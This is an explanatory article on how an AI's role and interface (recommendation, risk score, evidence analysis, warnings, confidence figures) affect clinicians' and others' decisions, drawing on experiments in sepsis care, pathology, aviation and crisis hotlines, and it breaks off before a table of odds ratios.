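# How an AI's Role and Interface Affect High-Stakes Human Decisions

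## What an AI's role is and how its effects are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) now contributes to decisions in hospitals, cockpits, courtrooms, emergency dispatch centers, military headquarters and personnel departments. A person usually makes the final decision, with input from the AI before or during it, such as a suggested answer, a forecast, a summary of the evidence or an objection. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and human-computer interaction compare these contributions because a model's accuracy alone does not determine how well people decide with it. People may decide no better with a very accurate model than they did before, and a less accurate model can still improve their decisions.

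An AI system's role, label and interface are easy to confuse. Its *role* is what it does in the decision, such as recommending, describing, analyzing, challenging or sorting cases. Its *label* is what an organization tells people the AI is, such as a tool, a teammate or an employee, regardless of what it does. Its *interface* is the screen or conversation that presents its output to the person, including the output's order and wording.

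### One estimate, four roles

An emergency doctor may have to judge whether a patient has sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis affects about 48.9 million people a year and kills about 11 million. A patient can die within hours of the first symptoms, but a blood culture, the standard test, takes at least eight hours, according to *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023). The doctor therefore has to decide on partial information, because waiting for more puts the patient at risk.

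Suppose a model estimates from a patient's record that the probability of sepsis is 62%. The hospital can use that estimate, and the readings it is based on, in at least four ways.

| Role | What the doctor sees | What she still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommender | "Treat for sepsis. Start antibiotics." | Accept or reject the advice |
| Descriptive support | "Sepsis risk: 62% (high)" | Decide whether that risk warrants treatment |
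| Analyzer | For sepsis: falling blood pressure, raised lactate. Against: no fever, and a recent operation that could explain the white cell count | Weigh the items and reach a diagnosis |
| Devil's advocate | After she enters "dehydration": the findings that dehydration does not explain | Defend her diagnosis or change it |

The hospital could introduce any of these as "the sepsis tool" or as "your AI colleague", which would change only the label. It could also change the interface, by choosing whether the 62% appears in an unobtrusive column of the patient list or in a pop-up that blocks the ordering screen, and whether the doctor sees it before or after she writes down her own impression.

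Real products can fall between describing and recommending. The Epic Sepsis Module, which many US hospitals run inside their electronic records, computes a risk score and alerts doctors and nurses when the score passes a threshold. Below the threshold it only describes the risk, but an alert comes close to a recommendation, which clinicians can agree with, disagree with or dismiss. The six clinicians whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed saw the module as useless, or even as a competitor. The researchers concluded that it helped only with the last of four steps (forming hypotheses, gathering data, testing the hypotheses, deciding), when the doctors wanted help with the earlier ones. Their redesign shows how uncertain the estimate is and suggests which missing laboratory test would reduce the uncertainty. Clinicians liked the prototype, but only six evaluated it, and their approval doesn't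 show that it improves diagnosis.

An experiment on sepsis treatment provides better evidence that the role matters. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians complex cases and the same model's output in one of three forms: one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions with the recommendation, 47.9% with the options to consider, 42.9% with the options to avoid, and 47.1% without AI.

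The difference between the recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant, even though the model was the same, but none of the three forms differed significantly from no AI. Role and interface also changed together, because a list of options makes a busier screen than a single line, and some physicians complained about opposing suggestions with similar confidence.

### From levels of automation to accept or reject

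*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is the standard reference on the parts a machine can take in a decision. It divides automation into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to any degree, so one system can automate one function heavily and another barely. A sepsis system might collect laboratory values automatically and turn them into a risk score, but offer no treatment advice and leave the infusion pump to the nurse. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to judge how much to automate each function first by the consequences for human performance, and then by the automation's reliability and the harm bad outcomes could cause.

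Two of the four roles fit this scheme well. A risk score automates analysis, and a recommendation automates the selection of an action. The devil's advocate fits badly because the scheme is based on how much work the machine takes over, and a machine that gives the doctor counterarguments still leaves the whole decision to her.

The idea of AI as an advisor comes from research on human advisors. Advisors in organizations make recommendations, but they also set out the pros and cons of each alternative or argue against the decision-maker's first idea. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which these other roles sometimes led to better decisions than recommendations did. The paper leaves out reassurance and emotional support, which human advisors also give, because it focuses on task performance. A related line of psychology studies the "judge-advisor system",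 in which one person receives advice and makes the final decision. Researchers on AI advice have adopted this arrangement, with the AI as advisor.

Older decision aids, often sets of rules written by experts, took many forms, but machine learning narrowed the range. Once models could predict outcomes well but not perfectly, research turned to whether people follow the prediction when they should, as Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) recount in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. The standard format became the recommender, in which the model gives an answer, perhaps with an explanation, and the person accepts or rejects it. Concerns about safety and accountability favored this format because a human stays formally in charge. It also suits experimenters, who can pick a task with a few fixed options and a known right answer, then count how often people follow the advice. As a result, much of what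 researchers know about AI advice is about recommenders.

### Trust, reliance and three ratios

Trust is an attitude, the belief that the AI can be depended on, while reliance is the behavior of letting its output determine the decision. For years, many researchers used questionnaires about trust to gauge whether people used a system well.

Trust in a system and reliance on it do not always match. Someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, without ever checking whether it is right. Someone else may distrust it but follow it because he has no alternative. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis (2026), stresses a deeper problem. Good use of advice means following it when it is correct and overruling it when it is not, and a general rating of the system cannot capture how a person responds from case to case. If an AI is right in 90 cases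 out of 100, a person who follows it every time will be 90% accurate and may well report high trust, but she will not have caught any of its errors.

Behavioral measures address this directly. Three are common, and Ma and colleagues define them as ratios:

- **Switch fraction** = decisions the person changed to match the AI ÷ decisions in which the person at first disagreed with the AI
- **Over-reliance** = wrong final decisions on cases with wrong AI advice ÷ all cases with wrong AI advice
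- **Under-reliance** = wrong final decisions on cases with correct AI advice ÷ all cases with correct AI advice

Suppose a doctor judges 100 patients with advice from an AI recommender that is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20. She initially disagrees with it in 40 cases and switches to its answer in 24 of those, a switch fraction of 60%. Her final decision is wrong in 12 of the 20 cases with bad advice (over-reliance of 60%) and in 8 of the 80 with good advice (under-reliance of 10%), for a total of 20 errors. A colleague who is wrong in 4 of the 20 and 16 of the 80 also makes 20 errors, but he needs different help because his over-reliance and under-reliance are both 20%.

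The ratios have weaknesses that matter for comparing roles. The switch fraction ignores whether the AI was right, and it requires people to answer before seeing the AI's advice. This makes the AI a second opinion, which may change how people use it. Over-reliance includes errors that people would have made alone. For example, a doctor who, unaided, would make mistakes on 30% of the cases the AI gets wrong would score 30% even without seeing its advice. An experiment therefore needs a group without AI, or a record of first answers, to show that the advice caused the errors.

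Over-reliance is also harder to measure when the AI doesn't recommend an answer. An analyzer picks out evidence but gives the person no answer to accept or reject, so researchers compare her decisions with a prediction she never saw. They count her as over-relying when she and the model are both wrong, though the evidence may have misled her or the case may have been hard for everyone.

People can also use advice without adopting it. In the sepsis treatment experiment, following every recommendation would have produced an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time, while physicians chose optimally 56.3% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues found that this was partly because physicians who received a poor recommendation often chose a treatment close to it, with slightly different amounts of fluid or medication, and these adjusted plans were frequently better. Counting only acceptances and rejections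 would record these adjustments as rejections.

Raees and Papangelis found 22 peer-reviewed studies since 2018 that assessed appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and 20 of them used novices as participants.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A yes-or-no judgment can be wrong in two ways. A doctor can miss a case of sepsis or raise a false alarm over a patient who does not have it. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of such judgments, separately measures how well a person distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it and how readily she says yes.

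The theory pictures each patient as producing some amount of evidence in the doctor's mind. Patients with sepsis tend to produce more and patients without it less, but the two bell curves overlap. The doctor says yes whenever the evidence passes her threshold. Let H be the hit rate, the share of true cases to which she says yes, and F the false alarm rate, the share of false cases to which she also says yes. Then

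d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.7) is 0.524 and Z(0.9) is 1.282. Z(0.3) and Z(0.1) are the same distances below zero.

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. When d′ is zero, the person cannot tell true cases from false ones. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive value means she demands a lot of evidence before saying yes (a "conservative" criterion), and a negative value means she demands little (a "liberal" one).

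Now give two doctors the same 100 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis.

| | First doctor | Second doctor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate (H) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| False alarm rate (F) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Missed cases | 15 | 5 |
| False alarms | 5 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Criterion (c) | +0.38 | −0.38 |

The two doctors have the same accuracy and signal-detection sensitivity, but their errors differ in how much they harm patients. The first misses 15 cases and prescribes 5 needless courses of antibiotics, while the second misses 5 cases and prescribes 15 needless courses. If a missed case does ten times the harm of a needless course, the first doctor's errors have a weighted total of 15 × 10 + 5 = 155, and the second's have a total of 5 × 10 + 15 = 65. In a criminal investigation, where "yes" means naming a suspect and a false alarm accuses an innocent person,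 false alarms could easily carry more weight than misses.

The best criterion also depends on how common the condition is. If the same two doctors see 1,000 patients of whom only 50 have sepsis, the first misses 15 and raises 95 false alarms, while the second misses 5 and raises 285. Their accuracy is no longer equal (89% against 71%), although neither has changed how she judges. If a miss still counts as ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the first doctor now does less harm (245 units against 335). A design that lowers people's thresholds could therefore be a benefit in one setting and a danger in another. The same is true of the alert threshold a hospital sets on a risk score, since the hospital is choosing a criterion for the machine.

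An AI's role can shift the criterion without this showing in the usual results. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) report that recommendations lowered people's thresholds while overall accuracy stayed level. They therefore argue that measures of performance and reliance are not enough. Signal detection formulas, however, need a yes-or-no question with a known answer, assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, and break down when someone scores exactly 0 or 1, which happens easily in short experiments.

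### People with AI against the better of the two alone

All these measures describe how a person uses the AI. Whether the pair is worth having depends on what it is compared with. "Human augmentation" means the person does better with AI than alone. "Human-AI synergy" means the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, which is a much harder test.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, humans working with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). By the same comparison, the combinations did worse on decisions among fixed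 options (g = −0.27). They did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

When people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the pool shows both patterns with the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and with the AI they reached 69%, still below the AI's own score. People alone classified images of birds with 81% accuracy, and with the AI they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. That is a hypothesis, but it fits the figures. As models improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel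 reviews, where the AI did better without people.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer synthesis by the same team, covers generative AI, which produces text and images, and shares almost no studies with the first. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the team ran small audits of their work. As in the first synthesis, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. In medicine, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached a compatible but more tentative conclusion that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

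The average has exceptions. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) describes people who solved problems with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and did better than GPT-4o alone. The paper attributes such gains to skill at getting useful answers and checking them for errors. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), synergy is also well documented when people and AI judge independently and a formula combines their answers. Problems seem to arise when the person sees the AI's output and has to decide what to do with it.

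In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and in most of the decision tasks the AI had worked out a complete answer. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The disappointing average therefore mostly reflects systems in which the AI gives input and a person decides. In the 2026 data, pairs that split the work did better on both comparisons, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that those experiments may have differed in other ways.

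## How a recommendation changes the judgment of the person who receives it

Most of the systems behind those averages were recommenders. An emergency doctor without AI has to decide whether her patient has sepsis. When the screen shows "Treat for sepsis", she also has to decide whether to believe the system. Benk and Miller argue that these two questions tend to merge, so that people judge the AI's output instead of judging the case.

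It is reasonable for a doctor to let a model's recommendation influence her judgment somewhat, because an answer from a usually accurate model is evidence. But the model's answer is based on the same blood pressure and lactate readings she has. If she counts those readings once when she looks at them and again when she reads the recommendation, she will feel surer than the evidence warrants. She may also stop looking sooner, which makes her less likely to notice when the model is wrong.

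### How much evidence people demand

Benk and Miller measured this with word puzzles. Participants saw 16 words, some of them deliberately misleading, and judged whether a given theme was present. The 290 participants, all from the UK, did ten practice rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without it. OpenAI's GPT-4 produced the AI's output in advance, and the researchers set its accuracy at 70%. One group worked without AI. The table shows the change in the other groups' criterion (c). A negative number means that people required less evidence before saying the theme was present.

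| What participants received | Change in criterion compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| A recommendation and a tool for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Hypothesis-driven support: evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups, but the kind of error did. All three groups that received a recommendation said yes on less evidence, including the group that could also explore alternatives. In the other two groups (the plain recommendation and the one with an explanation), the threshold for saying yes also fell between the practice and test rounds, which did not happen without AI or with hypothesis-driven support. Participants spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each decision with hypothesis-driven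 support, compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation.

Whether this shift does harm depends on how bad each kind of error is, as with the two sepsis doctors, though Benk and Miller call it a "hidden bias". The baseline criterion in their study was 1.16, which is very strict, and even the largest shift only lowered it to 0.82. If true and false themes were equally common and both errors equally bad, the best criterion would be zero, and every group would have been too strict.

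Suppose someone with a sensitivity of 1.5 judges 100 themes, 50 of which are present. With a criterion of 1.16, she finds about 17 of the 50 and raises one or two false alarms. With a criterion of 0.82, she finds about 24 and raises three. The lower criterion is worse only if a false alarm is more than about four times as harmful as a miss. That may be true for a forensic analyst who names suspects, which is Benk and Miller's example, but probably not for sepsis screening.

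The shift may also have a simpler cause than a change in people's standards. If GPT-4 answered "present" more often than people did by themselves, then people who copied some of its answers would say "present" more often too. This would lower their calculated threshold, c, even if they were as strict as before whenever they judged the words themselves.

The participants were also lay people. Those who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity, but their criterion did not differ. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise does not protect against the shift. But knowledge of word puzzles is a weak substitute for years of professional practice, so the conclusion needs evidence from people who make such judgments for a living.

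### Automation bias and anchoring in professionals

Research on professionals mostly describes the effect of a recommendation as automation bias or anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. It can lead a person to adopt a wrong answer (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). Anchoring is the tendency for a number or answer seen first to pull later judgments toward it. Even a doctor who examines the case carefully can be anchored, because she starts from the AI's number and adjusts too little.

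When the advice is a number, researchers can measure its pull as the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move from their first estimate toward the advisor's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI gives 40% and she settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. People typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3. A weight of 0.5 would be sensible if the advisor were as good as the person and had judged independently, so a substantial weight is not in itself a mistake.

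In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied both mechanisms in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumor cells, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. Laboratories need this percentage because a genetic test on a tumor is reliable only if the sample contains enough tumor DNA. The experts worked against a ten-second countdown for half of each round. The AI was a working model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

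The AI reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumor cells, so the researchers also checked which side of that threshold each estimate fell on. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the expert crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake, but 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one.

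Rosbach and colleagues report a 7% rate of automation bias, which is the 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 assessments. Those assessments include cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. But experts who make an estimate from the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give different answers, so a few of the 38 changes might have happened without any AI.

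To measure anchoring, the researchers modeled each final estimate as a mix of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. Without the countdown, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41. With it, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. Part of the AI's weight may reflect the image that both the expert and the model saw, since a better second look at it would also bring the expert closer to a good model. But experts still moved toward the AI's estimate, though less, when it was poor, and a better second look cannot explain that. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent (there were 19 in each half), but their average error grew from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points.

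More experienced experts relied less on the AI, which suggests that expertise offers some protection. Confidence was a poor guide, because experts felt more confident with AI than without it (3.64 versus 3.30 on a five-point scale) and relied on it more in the assessments they felt most confident about.

A pathologist who adopts one bad estimate might learn from the outcome. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026, PLOS Digital Health) tested whether physicians do this in two experiments. In the first, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labeled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The labels strongly implied whom to treat, though they did not name an action. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

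The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians still gave it to 89% of the patients labeled "high" and 56% of those labeled "low". At those rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover, but only 14 of the 30 "low" ones. Physicians afterward rated the drug's effectiveness at an average of 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group, on a scale where the correct answer was 50 for both.

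In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. Physicians still treated 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively.

The label probably affected which evidence the physicians collected. A physician who rarely treats "low" patients sees few of them recover after treatment, so her impression that the drug suits them less well seems confirmed. In both experiments, physicians who gave the drug to more "low" patients also rated it more effective for them. Trust had little to do with this, since in the first experiment neither the physicians' general attitudes toward AI nor how reliable they judged this AI to be predicted how often they gave the drug.

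These results do not show that an AI's labels mislead physicians more than other labels would, because no group received the labels from a human colleague or worked without labels. The same team had also found the same pattern in the general public with a classification that it did not attribute to AI. People tend to credit useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, so the AI's labels explain the difference between the two groups of patients in the second experiment but not the whole illusion. The physicians' profession was self-reported on a recruitment website, and they had no patient histories to consult. Real clinicians have more information, but they rarely see 60 immediate, unambiguous outcomes in a row.

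### Accuracy and confidence figures

Designers seldom show a recommendation alone. They add figures, explanations, sources, marks or warnings, usually hoping that people will follow good advice and reject bad advice. Telling people when the AI is likely to be wrong has improved decisions more than giving them reasons why its answer is right.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to communicate an AI's performance. The 272 participants used a table of facts about a person, such as age, education and working hours, to judge whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice rounds, each participant made 40 judgments and learned after each one whether it was correct. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases.

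| What participants saw | Share of correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction, and the AI's confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| The prediction, its overall accuracy, and its accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the people without AI, and they also did slightly better than the AI alone. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy doesn't help with a particular case, because the figure is the same for the 32 good predictions and the 8 bad ones. People can use a figure that varies from case to case to decide which predictions to examine more closely.

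A confidence figure can also mislead the person who sees it. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight errors so that the figure was suitably low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw either kind of case-level figure were less likely to follow the low-confidence errors and more likely to follow the high-confidence ones. A hospital that displays confidence figures therefore needs to know how often its model assigns high confidence to wrong predictions about its own patients.

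*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies the results of the same experiment to medicine. It recommends showing doctors how the AI has performed on similar past cases and describes this as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The results do not support preferring this design to plain confidence figures, which produced a score at least as high. The two designs did not differ significantly on the overconfident errors, and both made people more likely to follow those errors than the prediction alone did. The participants were guessing incomes, and none took part as a physician.

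*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found that telling people how well a model performed on particular groups of cases helped them correct its failures and rely on it more where it was accurate. The studies had 225 participants and covered three domains.

People respond to confidence figures even when the figures are uninformative. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 participants to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They balanced the claims so that high certainty was no more common among correct verdicts than among wrong ones. Participants used the verdict 63% of the time when the AI's stated certainty was high and 47% when it was low.

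### Explanations and evidence

In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on reliance, confidence or trust, although an explanation gives people something to check and so might help them spot bad advice. People who read why the AI had reached its verdict used wrong verdicts 39% of the time, compared with 32% for those who read why it was more or less certain and 36% for those who saw only the verdict and a percentage. Participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the verdict and percentage alone.

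*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations from a large language model made people rely on AI predictions more often. Much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and the accuracy of people's decisions did not change. People who saw the predictions without explanations were better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

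*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a much harder task, which people alone got right 24.6% of the time. Showing them the AI's prediction raised accuracy to between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding an explanation, a heatmap or the predicted probabilities made no significant difference. People who read explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%. But people who saw probabilities also accepted fewer of the AI's correct predictions (75.8% against 84.2%), which helps explain why total accuracy stayed about the same.

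A fluent argument for a wrong answer can give a person a reason to accept it that she would not have thought of herself. This would also fit the word puzzles, where the recommendation with an explanation lowered the threshold most. The order may matter too. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw a model's explanation first.

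Unlike an explanation, evidence lets the person reach her own conclusion. Each claim in the fact-checking experiment came with two source documents, which participants could open beside the AI's verdict. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies, where the sources were links to other websites, people clicked them only 10 to 28% of the time. Putting the evidence on the same screen seems to account for much of the difference, although the instructions also focused participants on checking the AI.

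Explanations partly replaced reading the documents. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Participants who trusted the AI more also said they used its explanations more and the evidence less. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the documents kept the explanations from causing over-reliance. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because every group had the documents.

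The form of the evidence may matter less than having access to it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged whether AI-generated answers about articles were correct. Some could consult a PDF, and others had one of two kinds of support for each answer. Accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 85.7%, and the differences were not significant.

When no answer is objectively correct, an explanation shows what the advisor cares about. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people eight everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. They used a questionnaire on each person's values to build three AI advisors. The first recommended the option that the person's values favored and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons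 the person cared less about. The third argued from the person's values but recommended the opposite choice.

Asked to choose which advisor they would consult, participants picked one who shared their reasons but made the opposite decision 40% of the time. They picked one who matched them on both 31% of the time, and one who shared only their decision 29% of the time. People may want advice that shows them another way to act on values they already hold. They can also agree with a recommendation without accepting the reasons for it, which is a problem for any system that counts acceptance as approval.

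The preference weakened when participants considered using the same advisors for new tasks, and many then wanted no AI at all. Across the same six situations, they declined every advisor in 12% of choices about whom to consult and in 38% of choices about which AI should act on their behalf. Park and colleagues measured which advisor people preferred, so their results don't show whether advice with congenial reasons leads to better decisions.

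### Marks on images

In radiology and dentistry, a recommendation is often a box or colored area drawn on the image. These marks direct the eye to a finding, which makes a correct finding easier to verify, but they may also draw attention away from the rest of the image.

*AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a randomized trial in the journal BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making that compared AI marks on X-rays with written AI recommendations. Sixty dental faculty members and 62 students looked for bone loss at the point where a tooth's roots divide. Accuracy was 87.8% without AI, 84.0% with marks and 84.4% with written recommendations. These differences were not statistically significant, so the title of Yesil's summary overstates the main result.

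On certain difficult teeth, students who saw the marks agreed with incorrect recommendations significantly more often. Faculty members who saw the marks reported lower confidence afterward than students did. This lower confidence came without any gain in accuracy, though it might be a healthy response to a fallible system. The pathologists' screen had also marked the cells that the model detected, and their estimates still moved toward the AI's number.

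### Warnings

The easiest thing to add to a recommendation is a warning that the AI can be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments with fictitious tissue samples. Participants classified each sample as positive or negative according to whether it had more dark or light cells, a task that people do well without help. The AI was right about every type of sample except one, which it always got wrong. After 60 samples, participants classified 25 more without the AI.

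In the first experiment, with 175 students, some were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some were told nothing about its accuracy. With the AI on, the three groups misclassified 13%, 20% and 29% of the critical samples, respectively. With it off, the rates were 7%, 13% and 19%, which suggests that some people had adopted the AI's mistake as their own rule.

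The only significant difference between groups was between students told "20% wrong" and students given no information, and it appeared in the later part of the phase with AI. By then the uninformed students were following the bad recommendations more and more often, while the warned students were as cautious as at the start. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasizing errors works better than emphasizing accuracy. The averages were in that direction, but the two wordings did not differ significantly.

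The uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups' estimates, yet they followed its errors most. The warning therefore seems to have worked by keeping people alert rather than by teaching them that the AI makes mistakes. It had no visible downside, since the groups did equally well on the samples the AI got right.

A general warning also reduced errors. In the second experiment, half of the 198 participants read that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. This group misclassified 17% of the critical samples while the AI was on, compared with about 30% among those who had not read the warning. After the researchers switched the AI off, the rates were roughly 14% and 28%.

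A sentence about error rates helped here, while the statement of 80% accuracy did nothing for people guessing incomes, probably because the AI's mistakes are easier to detect in the tissue task. Anyone who looks carefully at a tissue sample can see which color is in the majority and catch the AI's mistake, but even an alert reader can't tell from a table of facts about a stranger whether a prediction about his income is wrong. Most clinical judgments lie somewhere between the two, and a warning should help most where the doctor can check the answer herself.

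The warning did not remove the harm, even on the easy task. In the third experiment, Vicente and Matute added a group that classified the samples without AI. People who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than that group.

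## Describing the situation versus telling the person what to do

Instead of showing a recommendation with a warning, a designer can have the AI report only the situation, as a risk score, a flag or a sensor reading. Human factors researchers call this a *status display*, and they call a screen that names an action a *command display*. Medical AI researchers usually call the two kinds of output descriptive and prescriptive.

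Suppose a crisis hotline worker takes a call about a man in a mental health emergency. One system shows her "flagged for risk of violence", and another shows her "call the police". With the flag, she still has to decide whether the risk is high enough to justify sending the police. As with sepsis, that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Medical staff who go alone to a violent man may get hurt, while a visit from the police can endanger a man who is not violent.

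Let p be the probability of violence, U the harm of sending only medical help to a violent man, and N the harm of sending the police to a nonviolent one. Calling the police does less harm on average when

p × U > (1 − p) × N, which is the same as p > N ÷ (N + U)

A worker who thinks a needless police visit is as bad as failing to call the police when they are needed should call when the risk is above 50%. A colleague who thinks the needless visit is four times as bad should call only above 80%. If the risk is 60%, they should act differently, even though they agree on the facts. If the system just tells them to call the police, they don't weigh the two mistakes themselves, because whoever designed the system has already chosen a cutoff.

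### Pilots in icing conditions

In 2001, the human factors researchers Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder published an experiment comparing the two displays in a flight simulator. Their 27 pilots flew 20 approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. The displays simulated a "smart icing system", a technology then under development. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe it as using the entire aircraft as an ice sensor by measuring how ice affects its performance and control in flight.

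Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, both groups did worse than the pilots who had no display. The drop in performance was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the system is perfectly reliable.

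Each group had only nine pilots, so a few individuals could have influenced the comparison. The status display also did not protect pilots from bad information. A pilot who believes a wrong report about the ice can reason correctly from it and still take the wrong action. Like a warning, a description helps people catch an error only if something about the case makes the error noticeable.

### Crisis calls and a biased model

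The hotline example comes from the best-known test of the two wordings in medicine. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts for an online experiment. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

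One group of participants worked without AI. The other four saw output from a biased or an unbiased model, in prescriptive or descriptive wording. The prescriptive wording for a police recommendation was "our model thinks you should call for police help", and the descriptive wording was "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the prescriptive version recommended medical help, the descriptive version showed no flag. The biased model was much more likely to suggest the police if the man was African-American or Muslim. The researchers created this bias by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on just 2,000 short sentences.

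The table gives the odds ratios for calling the police, with 95% confidence intervals. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two situations. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If a clinician calls the police for 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 means that she calls them for about 40% of African-American men in the same circumstances.

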